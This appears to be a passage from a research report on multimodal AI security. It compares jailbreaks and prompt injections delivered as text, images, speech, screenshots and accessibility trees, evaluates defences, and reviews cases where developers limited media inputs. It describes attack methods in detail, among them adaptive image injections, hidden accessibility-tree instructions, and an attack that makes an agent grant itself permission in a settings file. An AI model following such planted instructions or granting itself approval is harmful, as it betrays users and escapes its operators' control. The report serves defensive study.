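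Whether jailbreaks work better in speech or text also depends on the model. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared typed and spoken versions of attacks that wrap a request in a story. Speech raised the average success rate on OpenAI's model by about ten percentage points, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to text. In VoxSafeBench, jailbreaks generally weakened refusals more in text than in speech. Converting speech to text could therefore help an attacker on some models.

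The case for transcripts is stronger for attacks that depend on sound. *JALMBench* (2025) found that attacks designed for audio, especially one called AdvWave, succeeded almost every time. Feng and colleagues' attack varied the accent, emotion, age and language of the voice. A transcript would remove all of these differences except language, as long as the recogniser wrote the same words each time.

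### Whether transcripts make models less useful

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a way to express what a transcript loses:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the correct answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) is how many bits of uncertainty about the answer the audio removes, and I(T; Y) is the same measure for the transcript. Suppose a speaker says "great" sincerely half the time and sarcastically the other half, and the tone always makes clear which. If the question is whether the speaker is sincere, I(A; Y) is one bit, and I(T; Y) is zero because the transcript is the same in both cases. Transcription therefore loses one bit, which no language model can recover from that transcript.

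For many tasks, converting speech to text first loses almost no accuracy. Billa compared four models that take audio directly with systems in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model reads the transcript. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on clear recordings. The transcript system in the table uses Whisper's large version and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Task | Transcript system | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
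|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common-sense question | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| Emotion | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

The transcript system beat the three open direct-audio models on almost everything, including emotion, where hearing the speaker's tone should have helped them. Only Gemini had a clear advantage on sarcasm.

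Some of these gaps could come from differences between the underlying language models, so Billa also compared each open model with a transcript system built on the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its counterpart. When both were wrong about a news topic, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On these tasks, an operator using such a model gains little from direct audio input, which adds attack surface.

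Transcripts also held up better in noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the transcript system lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks that depend on words. The direct-audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on opinions and common-sense questions. Gemini was 2 points ahead at judging opinions in clear recordings but 5.6 points behind in noise.

People whose speech the recogniser transcribes badly would benefit less. In the VoxSafeBench recordings, Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong in 9.2% of clips with African English accents and 6.8% of those with Indian English accents, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% of clips in varieties of Chinese. The clips were mostly synthetic, so the voice generator may have caused some of the errors.

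Billa's direct-audio models are small or several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of tone. The tasks also leave out music, machine noise and other sounds that a transcript can't represent. A transcript can't replace audio input in products that depend on those sounds.

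## Choosing the input channel by who supplied the content

Instructions planted by a third party are often most dangerous as text, so converting images and speech to text may not be the safer choice. An operator can sometimes reduce prompt injection by sending outsiders' writing to the model as an image and keeping the user's request as text.

### Why models obey typed instructions more readily

The best evidence for the instruction-following gap is the conflict experiment described earlier. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues wrote 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions. They swapped which instruction was in the image and which came first, so neither wording nor order could explain a consistent preference. The preference for typed instructions was weakest in Claude Haiku 4.5 and strongest in Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6.

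In tests by Liu and colleagues, page images contained planted commands to add a marker to the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out 91% of these commands but carried out only 38%. It carried out all of them when the user gave it permission to follow the instructions on the page, so poor reading doesn't explain the gap.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, while images mostly appear in training as things to describe. To check this, the researchers compared open models before and after instruction training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the training raised the success rate of planted instructions from 2.4% to 69.0% when they were typed, but only from 0% to 4.8% when they were in images. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap before it, with success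 rates of 50.0% for typed instructions and 2.4% for those in images.

### Rendering outsiders' text as an image

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary. It converts every user-supplied document and every tool result into an image of black text on a white background. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. Pictionary converts all tool results because it usually can't identify the ones an attacker wrote.

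In the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do), the attacker controls the text of one document or tool result. The attacker can query the agent without limit and read its replies, but has no access to the weights and can't change the user's request. The threat model excludes attacks that arrive as images.

The researchers used two benchmarks. Their own, DirectInject, hides an instruction in an article, résumé, email or code, and counts any call to the attacker's chosen function as a success. AgentDojo gives an agent banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. Its rule is stricter, so a transfer counts only if the money goes to the account the attacker chose.

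They first tried seven fixed attacks, then three adaptive methods: a program that learned short additions to an attack, an AI agent that rewrote whole attacks, and the human experts mentioned earlier, who submitted 2,894 attacks. The researchers replayed every attack they had found, as text and as an image, against each model and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo, with adaptive results for the banking tasks only.

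| Model | Fixed attacks, text → image | Adaptive attacks, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

On DirectInject, the two automated methods together succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 100% of cases with text and 17.8% with images. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 98.2% with text and 10.7% with images.

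Pictionary helped some models a great deal, but it barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite against adaptive attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each improved by only about one task. Claude Haiku 4.5's high starting attack success rate on AgentDojo depends on the set-up, because the researchers had told it to act without asking for clarification. When the model had its usual instructions, no attack in their trials succeeded, and it often held back from making vaguely described payments.

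The success rates for image attacks may also be too low. On AgentDojo, the AI agent's best attack designed for images succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 4.0% of cases, while an attack designed for text succeeded in 21.3% when drawn as an image, so the agent's search had evidently missed some strong image attacks. Liu and colleagues found that making more attempts can nearly eliminate the difference between images and text. With one attempt, commands to add a marker succeeded 37 percentage points less often on Qwen3-VL-8B as images than as text. With eight differently worded attempts, the difference was 3 points. GPT-5-nano, however, remained more resistant to images regardless of the number of attempts.

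### What rendering costs

Drawing text as an image causes the most trouble when a task depends on exact characters. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real software faults. With Pictionary, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on 100 of these tasks fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%. The agent must quote a line of code exactly to change it. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quotation didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although the agent could try again.

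Performance fell less on customer service tasks. On τ²-Bench, which simulates airline and telephone support, all three models scored within 2.1 percentage points of their text results. Misread numbers could still matter in such work, since Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors in about 7% of the words containing digits, email addresses or web links when transcribing AgentDojo pages.

Replacing text with images also raised the price of a complete task by 26% to 55%, depending on the model and benchmark. Long documents need several images, because a model's software may shrink or reject a very tall one. On tasks with long tool results, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 90% of the time with text, 14% with a single tall image and 99% with the pages as separate images.

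An operator can't avoid these drawbacks just by making the images clearer. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging the type and widening the image each raised the success rate of commands to replace the answer by more than 25 percentage points. The coarsest images gave more protection but lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 48.7 to 42.2. Even at the normal size, the model scored 36.7 with images and 59.2 with text on questions that required combining two passages. Most of the other five models lost little or nothing on those questions with images.

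### How training can close the gap

If the gap comes from training, different training should shrink it. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models on about 12,400 harmless instructions presented as images. Instructions planted in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, even though none of the training examples contained an attack. A developer could accidentally cause the same change when teaching a model to operate a computer from screenshots. An operator who relies on Pictionary should measure the gap again whenever the model changes.

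For now, attacks also succeed less often through speech than through text. The researchers had a synthetic voice read the untrusted text aloud and gave the models the recording without a transcript. Fixed attacks on GPT-Audio Mini succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 27.3% with text, and those on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus succeeded in 15.8%, compared with 50.5%. The researchers present this as a demonstration and don't recommend deploying it. Voice assistants have to follow spoken requests, so training models to do that may weaken this protection.

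### Attacks that arrive as images

Models readily follow instructions written in an image when nothing competes with them. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested 12 ways of writing an instruction across a photograph, and they succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases.

Attacks are harder when the user has asked for something, as real users normally do. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added a line of text to scanned documents while the user asked an unrelated question about them. The line supplied the start of the reply the attacker wanted, rather than asking the model to abandon the user's task. An AI system then refined the wording, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. Earlier methods made commercial models call the attacker's chosen tool in at most 18% of cases. The new attack succeeded in 47% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

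This result also suggests a weakness in Pictionary. The attack consists of ordinary writing, so an attacker could put the same words in a text document and let the defence draw them as an image. The attack might not work as well this way, because Chen, Tsai and colleagues placed their images in the user's message and expect the attack to be weaker in a tool result, which models learn to trust less.

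Images can also strengthen an attack made with text. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can run on a user's computer and answer messages in a public chat channel. Its instructions include a warning not to obey strangers. Text attacks succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that combined text with an image succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Accepting images from outsiders can therefore make a system less safe, even though converting outsiders' text into an image can make it safer.

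### How rendering could help a jailbreak

Models tend to be less likely to obey instructions in images, but also worse at refusing harmful requests in them. Using images can therefore be safer against one attacker and more dangerous against another. Pictionary converts documents that users upload into images, so a user could put a harmful request in a text file and have it reach the model as a typographic image, even if the operator had blocked image uploads. This risk is an inference, because DirectInject and AgentDojo measure unwanted actions, not refusals. An operator could reduce it by running a text filter on each document before converting it.

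### Converting outsiders' images to text

Liu and colleagues tested whether converting a third party's image to text makes planted instructions more effective. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B documents containing planted commands to add a marker or change the answer's format. The model followed 71.0% of the commands in the original text and 1.1% in images of the same pages. When OCR software converted those images back to text, the model followed 41.8%, even though the software misread some of the text.

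The test covers one small open model and harmless commands, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere. Chen, Tsai and colleagues found that it can also help to keep the image and add an OCR transcript, surrounded by warnings not to follow any instructions in it. The table compares this with two simpler defences against their attack.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
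|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat writing in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The researchers had optimised the attacks against models without these defences, so adding any text may have been enough to disrupt them. An attacker who planned for the transcript might do better.

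Together, the two studies are a reason not to replace a stranger's image with ordinary, unmarked text. An operator could instead extract the words with OCR and draw them as a new, plain image. That would remove any pixels optimised to attack the model while still presenting the words as an image, though neither study tested this combination.

It is difficult to remove a planted instruction after the encoder has processed the image. When Liu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-VL-8B from using the vectors at the position of a typed command, the model never carried out the command. When they did the same for commands in an image, the success rate of formatting commands fell only from 79% to 76%, because the encoder had spread the information across the page. Software that blanks out suspicious writing should therefore do so in the original pixels.

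### Agents that read page text and agents that read screenshots

An agent that uses websites or apps can receive screenshots, text or both. The text often comes from the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen that screen readers also use. Most of the evidence either suggests that agents relying on screenshots are easier to hijack or shows no clear difference. They would be harder to hijack if the gap applied here in a simple way.

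*RedTeamCUA* (2025) planted instructions in forum posts, shared documents and chat messages, and tested agents that received screenshots with and without an accessibility tree. *AdInject* (2025) added screenshots to agents that already had the tree and measured how often they clicked on malicious advertisements. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also added screenshots to the tree, in a calendar app. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) did the same with MobileRun, software that lets a model operate an Android phone.

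| Study and model | Change | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| *RedTeamCUA*, GPT-4o | Tree added to screenshots | 66% → 54% |
| *RedTeamCUA*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tree added to screenshots | 39% → 33% |
| *AdInject*, GPT-4o | Screenshots added to tree | 73% → 94% |
| *AdInject*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots added to tree | 38% → 67% |
| *It's a TRAP!*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Screenshots added to tree | 9% → 10% (not significant) |
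| Deivasigamani and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, acting directly | Screenshots added to tree | 85% → 90% |
| Deivasigamani and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, planning first | Screenshots added to tree | 89% → 62% |

These comparisons don't support switching to screenshots as a defence, though none of them tests text alone against screenshots alone, and several of the models are old. One possible reason is that an advertisement or pop-up can look like a normal step in the user's task, so the model can click on it without following an outsider's instructions. Training agents to act on screenshots may also have narrowed the gap between text and screenshots.

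Newer adaptive attacks succeed about equally often against both designs. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups that resembled ordinary sign-in notices or security checks but led to malicious pages or downloads. Averaged across the defences they tried, the attacks succeeded in 91.87% of cases against agents that had only screenshots and 91.99% against agents that also had a list of page elements. The list gave each button's label but not its destination, which would have been the most useful warning sign.

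OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent ignored planted instructions in 99.5% of tests with its text browser and 95% with its visual browser. These rates can't be used to compare the browsers' safety because the text tests were synthetic, while the visual tests came from scenarios that red teamers had found.

Accessibility trees carry their own risk because they can contain text that never appears on the screen. Deivasigamani and colleagues used such text to hide an instruction that told the agent to look up a phone's software build number and report it. On MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 95% of 20 runs with Gemma 4 31B and 65% with Qwen3.6 35B. The researchers suggest comparing the tree with the screenshot and flagging text that appears only in the tree.

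Developers may choose between screenshots and accessibility trees based on usefulness rather than security. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) finds that agents doing hospital paperwork generally complete more tasks with accessibility trees than with screenshots alone. But *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots for its main tests because they are available on every platform, while accessibility trees are sometimes incomplete or missing.

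### Rules for different suppliers

One rule for all images will often be wrong, because the likely attacks depend on who supplied the input. An assistant might accept photos its user took but ignore pictures from websites. This rule blocks many prompt injections while still letting a blind user photograph a medicine label, but it does nothing against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The quiz assistant needs nearly the opposite rule, since its pupils are the most likely attackers.

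The following rules are inferences from the results above, and an operator would need to test them on its own model.

| Input | Main concern | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| User's typed request | Jailbreak | Keep as text and apply the usual filters |
| User's own photo | Jailbreak, or a stranger's writing in the scene | Check any writing for harmful requests, and never treat it as permission to act |
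| Web page, email or shared document | Prompt injection | Draw as an image if the model has a large gap and the task doesn't need exact characters |
| Image or recording from a stranger | Prompt injection | Leave out unless the task needs it, and don't pass on its words as ordinary text |

These rules depend on knowing where content came from. A user can download a picture and upload it as their own, and a photo the user did take can include a poster that someone else wrote. An agent can lose track of a source when it summarises a web page and saves the summary. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend, but did not test, labelling each piece of content with its source when it arrives and keeping the label as it moves through the system.

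### Asking before acting

Asking users to approve actions can also limit the harm after a model reads something malicious. *RedTeamCUA* tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that can pause for this approval. Attacks succeeded in at least one of three runs for 30.9% of cases without these checks and 7.6% with them. The test doesn't measure how often a hurried user would approve a harmful action.

Letting the agent gather information but not act on it can be safer still. When users asked an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find instructions online and carry them out, attacks succeeded in 47% of cases, compared with none when users asked it only to report the instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks still succeeded in 37% of cases when it only had to report.

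Agents don't always request approval when they should. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent requested approval in 91% of the cases that called for it, a figure the company considers an underestimate, and in every financial transaction tested. When the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, it also paused if the user stopped watching.

A request for approval must show what the action will do. In tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, an innocent-looking button could download a malicious file, so a user shown only the button's label would have no reason to object. The software should instead show the destination of the button's link.

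The agent must also not be able to grant itself approval. In the OpenClaw attack, the image made the agent write a false permission into a settings file that the agent would later load as trusted instructions. An operator can prevent this by storing permissions where the agent can't change them.

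## Cases in which developers withheld or limited media inputs

An operator can only choose among the inputs a developer offers, and developers have sometimes withheld image, video or voice inputs. Some of these limits aim to stop attacks on the model, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, while others aim to stop users from copying people's faces or voices without consent. That kind of misuse often needs no attack, because the model does what the user asks.

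| Product | What the developer limited | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Image input, to selected testers | Finding jailbreaks, errors and privacy risks before release |
| GPT-4o (2024) | A new voice mode, to a few subscribers, with preset voices only | Testing, and preventing imitation of real voices |
| Sora 2 (2025) | Uploads of videos and of photos showing real people | Preventing misuse of people's likenesses |
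| Grok on X (2026) | Edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Preventing misuse of people's likenesses |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode (2026) | Images from the web, but not uploads | Preventing data theft through prompt injection |
| Apple's Lockdown Mode (2022) | Most types of message attachment | Preventing spyware attacks on phones and computers |

### GPT-4's image input

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but at first most people could give it only text. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that selected testers began using image input that March, six months before the company announced a general release on September 25. Developers could not build image input into their own products until November 6, according to *GPT-4 with Vision*, a guide from the computer-vision company Roboflow.

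OpenAI wanted to learn from early testers how to release image input responsibly. More than a thousand of them tried the model over three months, and the company examined samples of their prompts for risky uses, such as identifying strangers or asking for medical advice. It also asked outside experts to look for failures.

During this time, OpenAI extended its text safety tests to images. It turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also took harmful test requests and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". With these additions, OpenAI's safety testing covered some image inputs.

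OpenAI then trained the model to refuse requests that mixed words and pictures, and used OCR so that its text filter could check any writing in an image. With these defences, the system refused every request in a set of screenshots. After the training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

The perfect score applied only to familiar requests in easily readable form. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released eight months later, complied with more than half of the coded image requests in Jia and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o is a different model, but the result suggests that tests with plain screenshots reveal little about disguised requests. OpenAI expected to find many more visual weaknesses once the public had access.

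The delay gave OpenAI time for this work, but we can't measure how much protection it provided without a comparison group, such as similar users who received the early version at the same time. OpenAI had only its chosen testers, who probably included few determined attackers.

Counting incidents before and after a release doesn't solve the problem, because the number of users changes too. Suppose 1,000 testers make 10 harmful requests in total, and 5 succeed. The developer then cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% and releases the model to a million people who behave the same way. They make 10,000 harmful requests, of which 500 succeed, so the number of harmful replies rises a hundredfold even though each request is a tenth as likely to succeed.

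### What these limits cost blind users

Blind people were among the first to use GPT-4's image input. OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, on an assistant that describes photos from a user's phone. The trial grew from nearly 200 testers to 16,000 by September 2023, when they requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes had about 500,000 blind and low-vision users, so roughly 97% of them did not yet have access.

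The wait had some benefit for blind users, because they often can't check the model's descriptions. One tester said the model had confidently named a menu item that wasn't there. Testers noticed that such errors became rarer and less serious during the trial and that the model got better at reading text.

Even so, Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street. The 2023 model was therefore not reliable enough to read the medicine label in the earlier example. Users could switch to a human volunteer to check an answer.

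OpenAI also limited what GPT-4V would reveal about people in photos because it was concerned about privacy and bias. It trained the model to refuse to identify them, which the model did more than 98% of the time, and to refuse most questions about traits such as age or race. But blind testers repeatedly asked what the people they met looked like, and some wanted descriptions of themselves.

In response, OpenAI said it was designing an exception that would let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. An exception for one product can reduce the harm to people who most need an input while keeping the limit for everyone else.

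### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without its new voice mode and later gave that mode to a small number of paying ChatGPT users, according to the technology site All Things How. The company published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shortly after this trial began.

OpenAI assessed risks that included GPT-4o identifying speakers by their voices and generating someone's voice without permission. In rare cases, the model had unintentionally imitated the person speaking to it. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* reports that OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier to detect any other voice in its output. These measures protect people from imitation but don't prevent spoken jailbreaks.

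OpenAI also reported that the model's safeguards became less reliable when a recording was noisy, low-quality or full of echoes, and that it was still working on a fix. Starting with a few users limited how many people could exploit this weakness but did not remove it. Kumar and colleagues later succeeded with added echoes, which suggests that the weakness persisted.

Users probably lost less from the staged release than from the delay to GPT-4's image input. OpenAI had already announced in September 2023 that ChatGPT would accept spoken questions, so people who found typing difficult had another way to use it. They had to wait only for more natural conversation, with replies in about a third of a second on average.

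### Photos and videos of real people in Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could work from a written description or an uploaded picture or video. When OpenAI launched the first version in December 2024, it let only some users upload photos or footage of a real person, as RightsTech's *Why OpenAI is only letting some Sora users create videos* (2024) reports. OpenAI wanted to refine its safety approach before extending the feature. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* presents the limit on face uploads as one part of a gradual release, along with a minimum age of 18.

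OpenAI set stricter rules for Sora 2 than for the previous version. It blocked all video uploads and photos that showed a realistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Real people could appear only if they had consented through a feature called cameo. OpenAI was concerned about videos that used someone's likeness without consent and videos that misled viewers.

OpenAI also tested the filters that check finished videos by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model built to fulfil every request. The filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used a person's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable videos in that category. In the other categories, they blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and 0.9% to 5.4% of acceptable ones.

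These figures help explain why a developer might want both defences, although they don't measure the effect of blocking uploads. A filter that misses 1.6% of unsafe videos lets through 1,600 of every 100,000. Blocking photos of real people makes many of those videos harder to create.

OpenAI loosened the rule in March 2026, almost six months after Sora 2's launch. It announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could upload photos of people, such as family and friends, and animate them after confirming that they had those people's consent. Users could lie about consent, so OpenAI relied more on its filters, which were stricter for these videos than for cameos and stricter still for pictures of children.

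Comparing abuse before and after this change would not isolate the effect of the upload block, because OpenAI introduced the stricter filters at the same time. There was also little time to collect evidence, because OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, about five weeks after the change.

### Grok's editing of photographs

Elon Musk's company xAI limited photo editing on its chatbot Grok only after widespread abuse. On the social network X, users replied to other people's posts and asked Grok's account to alter the photos in them. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok made on X between December 25, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18. Grok carried out simple requests, so users didn't need a jailbreak.

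Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports a campaign group's estimate for an 11-day period before the limits. The estimate includes images made from text alone, so it doesn't show how many came from photos of real people. It also relies on an AI tool to classify images as sexualised.

On January 9, X restricted image generation and editing through Grok to paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that this was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images on X in countries where they are illegal.

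By January 13–14, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics. This drop happened before the second announcement, so that announcement can't fully explain it. The paywall had also changed who was using the tool. Verified users made 22% of the images before January 9 and almost all of them afterwards. These figures are shares of images rather than counts, so they can't show how many fewer people were harmed.

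According to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, the new editing rule applied to Grok on X, but it applied to the separate Grok app only in countries where such editing is illegal. AI Forensics found that people could still use Grok on January 20 to make sexualised images of individuals.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened a case in January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and by mid-October it was deciding whether X had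 broken the law.

CIR's *Grok'd* notes that ChatGPT, which filters unsafe prompts, and Google's Nano Banana, which prohibits sexually explicit content, have been far less visibly abused than Grok. Their safeguards may be responsible, but part of the difference is that Grok posted its images publicly on X, while a user of a separate chatbot can keep the results private.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

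In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT security setting that lets users give up some features in return for more protection. OpenAI first offered it to organisations such as businesses and schools, mainly to protect people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams. The company began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

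ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits its connections to the outside world, which is meant to prevent a prompt injection from sending private data to an attacker. Users can still upload images, but ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages and can't fetch images from the web. Displaying a web image can leak data because the software must contact the image's address, and a planted instruction might make the model include private information in that address.

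In the help page *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answer. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, explains that the mode can be useful anyway, because an attacker can only steal data this way if the system holds private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules to restrict sending information out, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

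OpenAI has not said how much Lockdown Mode lowers the success rate of data theft. Users lose live browsing, agent mode and the deep research tool, although they can turn the mode off for a single chat. They can still upload images, so a blind user can ask for a description of a photo.

### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode restricts incoming media to protect the few people whom sophisticated spyware might target. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, the mode blocks most types of message attachment, apart from certain images, videos and audio. Some images on websites may not appear. The mode also blocks FaceTime calls from anyone the user hasn't called in the past 30 days.

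There is some evidence that Lockdown Mode works against real attacks. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes spyware that infected iPhones through attachments containing malicious images, without any action by the victim. The researchers believed Lockdown Mode would block it. Security expert Patrick Wardle, quoted by SC Media, attributes the mode's success to the smaller attack surface. In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device with the mode turned on, according to heise online's *Apple*.

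Apple's record with Lockdown Mode is encouraging, but it doesn't give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attacks the mode has faced and Apple can count only those that someone discovers. According to Digital Trends, Citizen Lab suspected that one spyware maker had learned to recognise phones in Lockdown Mode, perhaps to avoid triggering notifications that would alert their owners.

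The method also suits phones better than AI models. Spyware of this kind exploits faults in the software that opens a file, so Apple can prevent many attacks by blocking file types that people rarely need. An ordinary photograph of a written instruction can be enough to attack a vision-language model, without a software fault or an unusual file type. To get comparable protection, an AI developer would have to block ordinary photographs too, including the ones that blind users need described.
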